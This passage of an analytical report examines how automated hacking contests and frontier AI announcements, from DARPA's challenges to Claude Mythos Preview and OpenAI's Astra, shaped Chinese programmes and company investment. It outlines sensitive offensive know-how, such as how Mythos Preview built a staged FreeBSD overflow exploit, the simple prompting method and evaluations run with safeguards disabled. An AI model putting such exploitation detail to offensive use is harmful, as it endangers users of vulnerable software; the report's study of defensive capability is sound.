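The demonstration also persuaded people in Washington. Brumley told CyberScoop that the contest was probably the first time the Defense Department had seen "autonomy in cyber". In 2017 the department gave ForAllSecure a two-year contract worth at least $1 million to look for flaws in military systems, including Navy ships and aircraft. The contract covered only defensive uses. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* announced a later contract, open to any part of the department or the intelligence agencies. Its ceiling was $45 million, twelve times the prize money in DARPA's final, though actual spending may have been lower. SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*, a summary of a Wired report, says that Mayhem found flaws in the control software of a commercial passenger plane and in OpenWRT, which runs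 on millions of networking devices.

The contest also helped launch a few companies and improved tools that other researchers used. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say the contest made angr, their code-analysis framework, much faster and more reliable, and that laboratories and companies around the world have since built on it. Giovanni Vigna, a member of Shellphish, told CyberScoop that he thought the Chinese company Huawei was among angr's users.

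DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* lists a lasting research community among the competition's expected benefits, but the agency never held a second one. It divided the research among separate programmes, which Cary thinks deprived American researchers of a common goal and a public reason to build complete systems. A single competition was consistent with DARPA's approach, since the agency designs its grand challenges to stimulate a field once and find the best technology available at the time. In ForAllSecure's podcast *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, one of Mayhem's developers said that the agency tries to get things moving when it sees a technology that is still a decade or more away. However, DARPA had held three challenges for autonomous vehicles.

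DARPA kept funding work in this area after the contest ended. The software company Galois won an $8.6 million contract under CHESS, a DARPA programme that combined human and machine analysis. That was more than twice the prize money in the 2016 final. By comparison, first prizes of $50,000 at seven Chinese contests would total $350,000.

### Was more American investment the right answer?

Cary concluded that the United States might need to invest more to keep whatever lead it had over China. He suggested public contests with prizes large enough to turn the winners into businesses.

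His comparison with China does not establish that the United States was falling behind. He sets a long series of Chinese contests against three DARPA programmes, but the number of contests is a poor measure of spending. He acknowledges that there might also have been classified American work. He also found that nobody had yet assembled a complete tool for finding, patching and exploiting flaws, so Chinese developers had not overtaken anyone in public.

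The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with Cary's own history of the Chinese programme. If a public American contest helped start it, China would presumably watch another one closely, and Cary doesn't discuss what it might learn. His position is still defensible, because Chinese policymakers already believed in the technology by 2021, and a second success could not have changed their minds as much as the first. The remaining danger was that new methods and code would lower China's costs, or that a visible American push would lead China to spend more to keep up. More American investment could still have been worthwhile if it got enough additional software repaired. Cary makes a plausible case that it would produce new businesses and better security, but he doesn't estimate how much, and he treats China's likely response only as a reason to act.

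His report shows how Chinese contests inspired by an American one became an argument for holding more in America. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2022) learned of the Chinese programme from Cary and wrote a column about it, also called *Robot Hacking Games*. He found it inexplicable that DARPA had stopped, and regretted that the PLA would be the first to learn whether automation favours attackers or defenders. The number of Chinese contests and the military's growing part in them worried both men, but neither showed that the Chinese machines worked well.

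### After 2021

Chinese experts were still asking for this kind of capability when Cary's account ends. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*, Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) urged China to build "equivalent capabilities" in automated attack and defence and to test them against opponents to make them practical sooner.

It is unclear whether the Robot Hacking Games continued under that name, but Chinese organisations have continued to hold automated hacking contests. In 2025 the technology company Tencent ran one in which 238 teams built agents, based on large language models, to break into computer systems without human help. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025) calls it China's first AI-focused contest of this kind, which suggests the university did not see it as a continuation of the earlier series. In August 2026 Hong Kong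 hosted the final of another contest, on AI for cyber defence. It attracted 290 teams, and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies helped organise it, according to Guangzhou Daily's *Final round of inaugural "AI x Cybersecurity Challenge" held* (2026).

China now has working tools, but the best documented ones rely on language models, whereas the machines in the Robot Hacking Games used fixed reasoning procedures, at least in the years Cary studied. Schneier assumed that most of those machines had moved to machine learning by 2022, but gave no source. In 2026 the Chinese security company NSFOCUS reported that its agent had reproduced 95% of the known vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a test in which an AI system must trigger a flaw from a short description of it. The agent combines GLM-5.3, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Zhipu, with NSFOCUS's own security expertise.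 The security company 360 also had AI tools by 2026.

The contests may have contributed less visibly, by training people or improving components such as fuzzers. Cary expected state hackers to take whatever was useful. He points to a report that the Chinese government took a prize-winning iPhone exploit from a hacking competition and used it for surveillance in Xinjiang. This is good evidence that the state uses what its competitions produce, but it involves a single exploit for one kind of phone, not a machine that finds exploits itself. Neither Cary nor Schneier connects any attack to a tool from the Robot Hacking Games. The military ran some of the contests, so a successful tool might never have become public.

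The later contests also suggest a limit on DARPA's influence. By 2025 language models had given Chinese organisers a new reason to stage automated hacking contests. If they would have staged them then even without the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA brought such contests to China at most about eight years early. The true figure is probably lower, because AlphaGo, WannaCry and Xi's goal might well have led to something similar before 2025.

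## Did the AI Cyber Challenge change what frontier AI companies built?

DARPA returned to automated security contests in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge. By then large language models could read and write code, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest with models, computing power or advice. People at three of those companies have since said it influenced their work, which makes the demonstration effect easier to trace than it was in China. But the companies were giving the teams free access to their products, so they presumably already thought language models might be good at security work.

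### Real code with planted flaws

DARPA ran the contest with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds medical research for the US government. *SoK*, a systematic study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that 42 teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024 and seven went on to the final a year later. Each team built a cyber reasoning system that had to work without human help, as in 2016.

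The new systems searched real open-source projects in C and Java rather than the simplified software of 2016. The projects included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers planted most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones but writing them afresh so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. In some tasks a system had to search a whole project, while in others it had to work out whether a recent code change had introduced a flaw. Eight of the 48 scored tasks had no planted flaws, so systems could find only flaws that were already in the software.

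A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Systems could earn another point by judging correctly whether a warning from a different analysis tool was genuine. They could also submit a report linking their findings about a single flaw, which earned up to 7 points if the links were right and lost points if any link was wrong. The value of a proof or patch fell steadily to half by the deadline. In a 12-hour task, a system that submitted both after three hours would have earned 1.75 points for the proof, 5.25 for the patch and 3.5 for linking them. The total of 10.5 points is six times what the proof alone would have earned.

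Teams scored no points for exploits, unlike in 2016. The organisers also tested each patch against every crashing input that they or any team had for that flaw, so a patch that blocked only one way of triggering the crash would fail. To discourage guessing, they multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its points, so teams could still experiment freely.

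The rules also required the teams to publish their source code, as Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, noted in *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*. Four of the seven finalists did so on 8 August 2025, the day of the results, and DARPA promised that the rest would follow within weeks. The contest therefore disclosed almost everything a demonstration can: the result, cost, methods and code.

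Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of how these systems work could help people build malicious tools, but argue that the benefits are greater because the systems repair flaws as well as find them. They also say the published systems are hard to reuse because the teams built them for large cloud clusters, while most developers need something that runs cheaply on one machine. The same obstacle would hinder a small criminal group, but probably not a large company or an intelligence agency.

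### What the finalists found

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the contest's database, later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

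The systems found 54 of the planted flaws in the final. Some accounts report this as 77% and others as 86%, because DARPA first announced that there were 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

| Planted flaws | Number | Share of 70 (original count) | Share of 63 (corrected count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

DARPA's corrected announcement still describes the 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that the systems patched, but it is the share of all 63 vulnerabilities. The systems patched 80% of the 54 they found.

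In the semifinal, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Some of the improvement in the final came from looser restrictions rather than better technology. The semifinal had confined the systems to a restrictive computing environment and accepted a patch only from a team that had triggered the flaw itself. The final dropped both restrictions, which helped systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

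DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. DARPA must have been counting a task as something smaller than one team's search of one project. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models during the final, and Zhang and colleagues report that Team Atlanta used 87% of the first budget and 59% of the second, or about $103,000 in total. Even if the other six teams had spent nothing, the average across seven teams and 53 projects would have been about $280 per attempt. The $152 figure therefore understates the cost of searching a whole project, though even Team Atlanta's $2,000 or so per project is cheap compared with skilled human labour.

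The contest's manager, Andrew Carney, said that members of the security community had gone from sceptics to "advocates and adopters" since it began. Demonstrations are supposed to change beliefs in this way, but Carney was describing his own programme, and language models were also improving quickly outside it.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta finished with 392.8 points, ahead of the security company Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori, an American and Korean team, with 210.7. Zhang and colleagues found that much of this gap came from reliability. The organisers released tasks in seven phases over about 143 hours, and the systems in second and third place stopped working after the third and fourth phases. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Theori was seven points ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but finished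 third because it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions.

To see how hard the tasks were, the researchers tried simple tools on them under ideal conditions. An ordinary fuzzer running on many processors found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, correctly patched 33 when the researchers gave it the crashing inputs. They concluded that a system applying these basic techniques reliably throughout would have finished in the top three.

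The finalists found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer had missed, which the researchers credit mainly to the language models' ability to understand code. Some of these flaws could only be reached with a properly structured PDF or spreadsheet, which random changes to a file almost never produce. Others could only be reached by an input that first passed certain checks, such as a compression step or a mathematical condition. A model could read the code and construct an input that passed them.

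Patching was less dependable. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic test for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found that the patches for 20 of those flaws were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Claude Code's model fees for the whole experiment came to $119.53, or less than $4 per correct patch, but checking its patches and those from a second tool took two person-weeks.

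Several of the people who wrote the study built competing systems or helped run the contest, including Taesoo Kim, Team Atlanta's leader. They had better access to the evidence than anyone else, and their conclusion that reliability mattered more than brilliance does little to flatter the finalists. It was also encouraging for a large AI company, which could fix crashes and full disks by adding engineers. A limit on what the models could understand would have been much harder to overcome.

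### Google chooses SQLite

The earliest of the three links dates from the semifinal, where Team Atlanta's system found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. One of SQLite's search features takes settings as pairs of names and values. If a user left out a value, the program read past the end of the list and crashed. The discovery earned no points because only planted flaws counted, and Team Atlanta admitted that human researchers might think it trivial.

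Google Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, had built a system called Naptime to help language models search for vulnerabilities. It grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. The Big Sleep team wrote that Team Atlanta's discovery had inspired them to test their agent on SQLite to see whether it could find something more serious.

They gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. The agent found a function that mishandled the number −1, which SQLite uses as a special marker for a row's identifier. The function treated −1 as an ordinary position in a list, so it could write to memory before the start of the list, which an attacker could probably have exploited. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had reached an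 official release. The team then tried to find the flaw again with a fuzzer, but hadn't found it after 150 hours of processor time.

Naptime came before the semifinal, so the contest can't have started Google's programme. The team says it started the programme because attackers kept exploiting close variants of flaws that software makers had already patched, and fuzzers were not catching them. The contest did change Google's target by the same mechanism as an attention hazard, but it drew the attention of defenders instead of attackers.

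The benefit was small. Without Team Atlanta's find, Google would probably have tested its agent on another popular program and might have found a flaw there. Google's team also thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably have been at least as effective as the agent. Still, testing SQLite led to a demonstration that impressed people, and Google called it the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

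### Anthropic assigns a research team

Anthropic linked its work to the contest in October 2025. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) explains that the cyber skills of the company's earlier models were a by-product of making them more useful in general. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic assigned a small research team to improve the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities in code and to test simulated computer systems for weaknesses. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies its models' dangerous capabilities, said that the contest "inspired us" to do this research, as did Google and XBOW, a start-up that automates security testing.

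That is a direct statement of motive from someone in a position to know, but Graham also named two other inspirations. The company's post adds another reason: attackers were already using Claude. One criminal had used it to run a large data-extortion scheme that would previously have needed a team, and an apparently Chinese espionage group had used it against telecommunications companies. Anthropic had discovered these cases on its own platform, and they would have given it a strong reason to help defenders even without DARPA's contest.

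The dates also make it unlikely that the final started the research. Anthropic published its post on 3 October, eight weeks after the results. In that time the team would have had to choose the skills, train the model, evaluate it and try it out with other companies. More likely, the semifinal or Anthropic's involvement as a supplier of models had already had some influence, and the final strengthened the case for work already under way.

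The contest therefore probably influenced staffing, and through it what Anthropic trained a frontier model to do. This is closer to frontier investment than Google's choice of target, but Anthropic describes the team as small, which suggests that the investment was modest.

It is harder to tell how much the research improved the model. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model only two months older, at finding vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, it succeeded on 28.9% of tasks with a limit of $2 per task, and on 66.7% with 30 attempts per task, which cost about $45 per task. General progress explains part of this. The later Mythos Preview was much more skilled without any specific security training, so the research for Sonnet 4.5 may have brought forward abilities that would soon have arrived anyway.

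Anthropic tried to keep the research defensive by avoiding improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as training in advanced exploitation or writing malware. But the improvement was not confined to defence. Sonnet 4.5 also solved 76.5% of the problems in Cybench, which come from hacking competitions, when it had ten attempts at each. Sonnet 3.7 had solved 35.9% earlier that year. One of the problems involved extracting malware from recorded network traffic and decrypting it, which is a defender's job, but hacking competitions also reward exploiting flaws.

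### The winners join Microsoft

Microsoft went further than Google or Anthropic by hiring people from the winning team. In *From research to reality*, an interview Microsoft published with its product announcements in July 2026, Kim said that he and several other members of Team Atlanta had joined the company together about six months earlier. When they were considering where to go after their win, Microsoft attracted them because it owns Windows and GitHub, one of the world's largest collections of code, and had engineers and computing power to spare.

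On 12 May 2026 Microsoft announced MDASH, a system that uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to find vulnerabilities. It had helped the company's researchers find 16 flaws in Windows, including four that could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* says that several of MDASH's developers came from Team Atlanta and that the system was built around what they had learned in the contest, above all how much engineering it takes for a language model to do professional security work. That lesson agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found about the final.

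MDASH first studies a program's code and its past changes to work out where an attacker might get in. Agents with narrow instructions then look for particular kinds of flaw. A second group of agents debates each suspected flaw. One argues as the software's developer, who tends to object that the program is behaving as intended, and another argues as an exploit writer. If they can't agree, MDASH treats the finding as less certain and checks it more thoroughly. It then merges duplicate findings and, where it can, constructs an input that triggers each flaw.

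The system clearly resembles Team Atlanta's contest entry, which combined several independent methods of finding flaws with eight patching agents, on the theory that different designs succeed in different cases. Although anyone could download that entry, Microsoft still wanted the people who had made it, probably because they knew which ideas had failed and how to make the rest work together. They had learned this at considerable expense. Kim said the team used more than 100 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, on a single OpenAI model during the contest.

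Kim also said that "every single activity" his group had undertaken at Microsoft was influenced by the contest. He was answering a question about how the contest had inspired MDASH, and he had good reason to praise a competition he had won. "Influenced" is also weaker than "caused". But the hiring, the dates and Microsoft's separate account of MDASH all support the conclusion that the contest brought together a team that Microsoft then used to start a new programme.

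The team also contributed to training a model. In July 2026 Microsoft introduced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the first security model it had trained in-house, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026). Kim said his group had worked with Microsoft's AI team on the model's training environment and supplied data from MDASH's earlier scans of internal projects. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), who run Microsoft's AI and security divisions, write in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that the model can handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handling the hardest. The combination costs half as much as the best previous version of MDASH.

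Microsoft advertised a score of 96% on CyberGym for this combination, but that figure counts any crash the system caused, even one unrelated to the target flaw. The system scored 90.4% when at least one of its attempts had to trigger the target flaw, and 86.3% when it had to choose a single attempt to submit, as the public ranking requires. The chart in Microsoft's announcement showed the competing models scoring between 83.2% and 85.6%. The new model therefore probably helped mainly by making searches cheaper. In the investment model, that lowers *c* for anyone who can use the new model, including defenders who could not otherwise afford to scan their code continuously.

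### Would Microsoft have built it anyway?

Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) explains the company's strategy as a response to cheaper, faster attacks and a growing amount of software to protect, and does not mention the contest. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws* (2026) also describes MDASH as a response to growing competition in AI security. By the time Microsoft had its own cyber model, Anthropic had previewed Mythos, Google had released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and Cisco had a security model too (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

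Microsoft had so much software to protect, and such competitors, that it would almost certainly have built something similar eventually. The contest mostly affected who built the system, how they designed it and how soon it was ready. Kim said that his group had gone from an idea to a production-ready system in six months. If Microsoft had not hired Team Atlanta and had started only when Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, then at that speed it would have had its system in about October instead of May. The contest would therefore have saved Microsoft about five months, or more if less experienced developers had worked more slowly. It would have saved less if Microsoft's existing security researchers had started before April, which is quite possible because some of them already specialised in attacking the company's own products.

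Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reports that within weeks of the announcement, engineers working on Windows, the Azure cloud service and the company's identity systems were using MDASH in their regular work. Five months can matter, because some of the flaws they found in that time would otherwise have stayed open for longer.

### From crashes to exploits

Kim's group is now trying to automate the step from a proof of vulnerability to a working exploit, a capability that the contest did not reward and that Anthropic had chosen not to train. The group belongs to FORGE, a new Microsoft laboratory whose name begins "Frontier Offensive Research". The name ends with "Generative Exploitation" in the current interview with Kim, but with "Generative Exploration" in an earlier copy of Microsoft's *From research to reality* and in Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative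 at Microsoft*.

The name is weak evidence of a change in purpose, because security companies commonly use "offensive research" to mean attacking their own products to fix them. The existing Microsoft group that does this has the same phrase in its title. The stated research plan is better evidence, and Kim's interview with Microsoft gives a defensive reason for it. A crash shows that a flaw exists but not how much damage an attacker could do with it. The group can build an exploit to find out whether the flaw lets someone take control of the program, so developers know how urgently they need to fix it. Developers can also rerun the exploit after patching the flaw to check whether it still works.

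There is a good case for this. Software makers often have more reported flaws than they can fix at once, and a demonstrated takeover is hard to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues' trouble with patches also shows why a better test would be useful. A patch that only hides a crash might pass the usual checks but fail against a real exploit. But exploits would catch only some bad patches. If a patch blocks the attack but breaks a legitimate function of the program, the exploit will fail without revealing the damage.

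The group has already produced exploits in its work on Linux, though it is unclear how far it automated them. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how FORGE used MDASH to investigate the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The work led to 59 reports, 38 accepted fixes, and eight demonstrated exploits that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Cen Zhang was also the first author of the study of the contest, and is another example of expertise moving from the contest to Microsoft.

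Anthropic in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026 are different companies with different responsibilities, so comparing them does not show one programme abandoning its principles. Microsoft has to decide which of its own flaws to fix first, while Anthropic was deciding what to teach a model that it would sell to the public. The contest's rules also moved away from attack, compared with those of 2016. The comparison does suggest that defenders who search seriously for flaws soon have practical reasons to want exploits as well. Contest rules can postpone that step, but they don't bind winners who have moved to new jobs.

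Defensive tools were already close to offensive ones during the contest. Team Atlanta called one part of its system an exploit generator, although it only had to trigger the contest's detectors. For one kind of Java flaw, the system had to make a program load a harmless component with a particular name. An attacker who could do that might load a harmful component instead.

Kim believes that defenders might now win for the first time, because a company can find and remove flaws in its code before it releases the software. This is an advantage only when attackers can't read the source code, so it doesn't apply to open-source software, which attackers can search as soon as the developers publish a change. Kim's group is also extending MDASH to check programs without their source code, such as many Windows device drivers. That would help Microsoft check other companies' software, but attackers,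 who usually lack source code too, would gain more from this ability than from a better way to search source code.

Microsoft limits access to reduce these risks. Suleyman and Gallot write that customers use MDASH in an isolated environment with no internet connection, and that Microsoft's own testers and an outside party examined the new model. These controls don't restrict the contest entries that anyone can download, or prevent rivals from learning from Microsoft's results that such a system is worth building.

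### Prize money and company budgets

The contest was small compared with the industry it may have influenced. Microsoft values it at $29.5 million, about eight times the prize money in the 2016 final. The three prizes for the 2025 final totaled $8.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the finalists to develop their systems, just over $1 million in total.

DARPA could not have changed the direction of frontier AI by outspending other investors. The whole prize pool is about 0.015% of $200 billion, the lower guess at total AI investment in 2023. That guess is rough and covers far more than frontier companies' security work, but a better figure probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

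The contest could have done so by changing how companies spent their own money, and the amounts differ greatly among the three companies. Google ran an experiment on one program instead of another, at little or no extra cost. Anthropic paid a small team of researchers, whom it might have assigned to the same work anyway because of the attacks on its platform. Microsoft hired several experienced people and gave them what Kim called a "huge amount of engineering resources", so it probably spent far more than the other two. If it spent more than $29.5 million on MDASH, the contest may have moved more money at Microsoft than DARPA paid out in prizes. But if Microsoft was going to build such a system within the year anyway, the contest would mostly have brought that spending forward rather than added to it.

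## How did rivals and investors respond to Claude Mythos Preview?

Unlike DARPA, which made the finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge publish their code, Anthropic gave only a few dozen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview when it publicly announced the model's capabilities on 7 April 2026. Anthropic intended this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, to give defenders time to repair important software before similar models became widely available. Rivals and investors saw the results without getting the model, so most of what they did next must have been a response to the news itself. But several rivals were already working on the same capability, and some apparent reactions were plans they had made earlier.

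### What Anthropic announced

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. In the Firefox experiment, it produced 181 exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause, from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

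One of the exploits was for FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD. For 17 years, FreeBSD's code for sharing files over a network had copied up to 400 bytes of incoming data into a space with room for 96. An attacker could overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and use them to make the system run fragments of its own code in a harmful order. Mythos Preview devised a sequence that took up more than 1,000 bytes, but only 200 would fit, so it split the attack into six requests. The first five put data in place and the sixth triggered the attack. The exploit let anyone on the internet take complete control of the server without a password. Mythos Preview developed it without human help after the initial prompt.

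The method was simple. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." They had it rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then ran separate copies of the model on different files, starting with the highest-rated. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Team Atlanta's winning entry in DARPA's contest was far more elaborate, with several search methods and eight patching agents.

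A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They turned up the 27-year-old flaw described earlier and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working exploit for any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. Its successful Linux exploits required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine.

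The most useful part of the announcement for rival AI companies may have been Anthropic's statement that these skills came from general progress, without special training. If that is right, a rival could get the same result without a hacking programme by continuing to make its models better at programming, which every leading company was already doing.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that around 40 organisations had access to the model, including the 12 members of Glasswing. Anthropic set the price for participants at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and committed $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and additional participants. The credits would pay for at least 5,000 searches like the one on OpenBSD. Anthropic later decided to expand access to about 200 partners, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access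 to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

In the investment model, the announcement raised observers' *p*, and its cost figures helped them estimate *c*. It did little to lower *c*, because a one-line prompt is useless without a model capable enough to use it, and Anthropic withheld both the model and the details of almost all the flaws. Companies with a comparable model of their own were best able to use the information, since they now knew they could get such results without complicated tooling.

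### OpenAI was three weeks behind

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided an outside check on Anthropic's claims. It had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI described this as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

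At the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in two of ten attempts. As Axios pointed out, Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, but OpenAI took about three weeks.

With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and two is meaningless. Anthropic may still have had some lead, though a much smaller one than it had expected. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three successes for GPT-5.5 and six for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

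GPT-5.5 can't have been a reaction to the announcement. Such models take months to train and test, so OpenAI must have been well into developing it before April, even if it heard about Mythos Preview a few weeks early. OpenAI was also already working on security. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*, its models' success rate in hacking competitions rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by the end of 2025. The company was then testing Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws and suggests fixes, and planning a "trusted access" programme for security professionals.

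In the spring, OpenAI used a programme of that name to give vetted defenders less restricted versions of its models. The plan was at least four months older than Glasswing, so the programme itself shouldn't count as new investment, even though it looked like an answer to Glasswing. Glasswing's announcement may still have brought in more applicants or led OpenAI to promote the programme harder.

The release of GPT-5.5 also supports what Anthropic said about training. Outsiders can't inspect how Anthropic made Mythos Preview, and a company has reasons to present a dangerous skill as an accident. But two companies' general-purpose models reached the same level within weeks of each other, and general progress is a natural explanation for that. AISI had already estimated in February that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models were well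 above that trend.

If Anthropic had kept quiet, rivals would still have learned about three weeks later, from AISI's test of GPT-5.5, that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. The announcement therefore made little difference to what they knew on that point. It probably made more difference to how many people paid attention. A success rate on a simulated network interests specialists, but anyone can understand a company saying that its model has found thousands of serious flaws in real software and is too risky to release widely. Politicians and fund managers who would have missed AISI's result would almost certainly have heard about Anthropic's announcement.

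### Did the announcement speed up later models?

The models of late 2026 are more likely to reflect a reaction, because companies had had eight months to change their plans. By then AISI had spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. It told the models to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password and gave them no further guidance. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168.

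Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through its hardest cybersecurity test. The prediction didn't get an entirely fair test, because a misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI had designed by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Still, the models did original security research to get in, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Even the specialists who measured this capability had more to learn after Mythos Preview, so later demonstrations could still change expert opinion.

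There is little sign that OpenAI built Astra in response to Anthropic. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company hurrying to match a rival would have been reluctant to wait, though OpenAI could have hurried earlier and slowed down at the end. The general progress that produced GPT-5.5 is enough to explain Astra too.

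Specialised security models are a more likely effect of the announcement. Google, Cisco and Microsoft all had one by July. Three months is long enough to adapt an existing model, though not to train a new frontier model from scratch. Microsoft had been developing MDASH since before the announcement, so at least part of its effort was not a response.

### Could people repeat the results with open models?

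Most people interested in the announcement could not train a frontier model, so their options depended on the models available to them, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without supervision. If those models could already repeat Anthropic's finds, people who read the announcement could do so that same week. Otherwise, they learned what would become possible later.

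The value of a replication test depends on how much of the search it leaves to the model. Anthropic spent up to $20,000 searching the OpenBSD code, and less than $50 on the run that found the oldest flaw. A tester who gives a cheaper model the right file and asks what is wrong with it has removed most of that search. Success would show that the model can recognise the flaw, which is useful to know, but not that it could have found the flaw among thousands of files without also raising many false alarms.

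The FreeBSD exploit has been partly replicated. Carlini and colleagues mention that an independent security company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. An expert using the older model could therefore already do the skilled half of the job, which was exploiting the flaw. Mythos Preview needed neither the expert's guidance nor the company's prior knowledge of where the flaw was.

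Open models were further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. That put it four to seven months behind the best closed models. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the current lag means open models can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models can.

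The same lag would have produced an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this inference because GLM-5.2 had matched models from before the jump in April, and might not show how quickly open models would make that jump. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and AISI reported that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American closed models. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a British assessment that open models may in 2027 have abilities comparable to those Astra showed in December.

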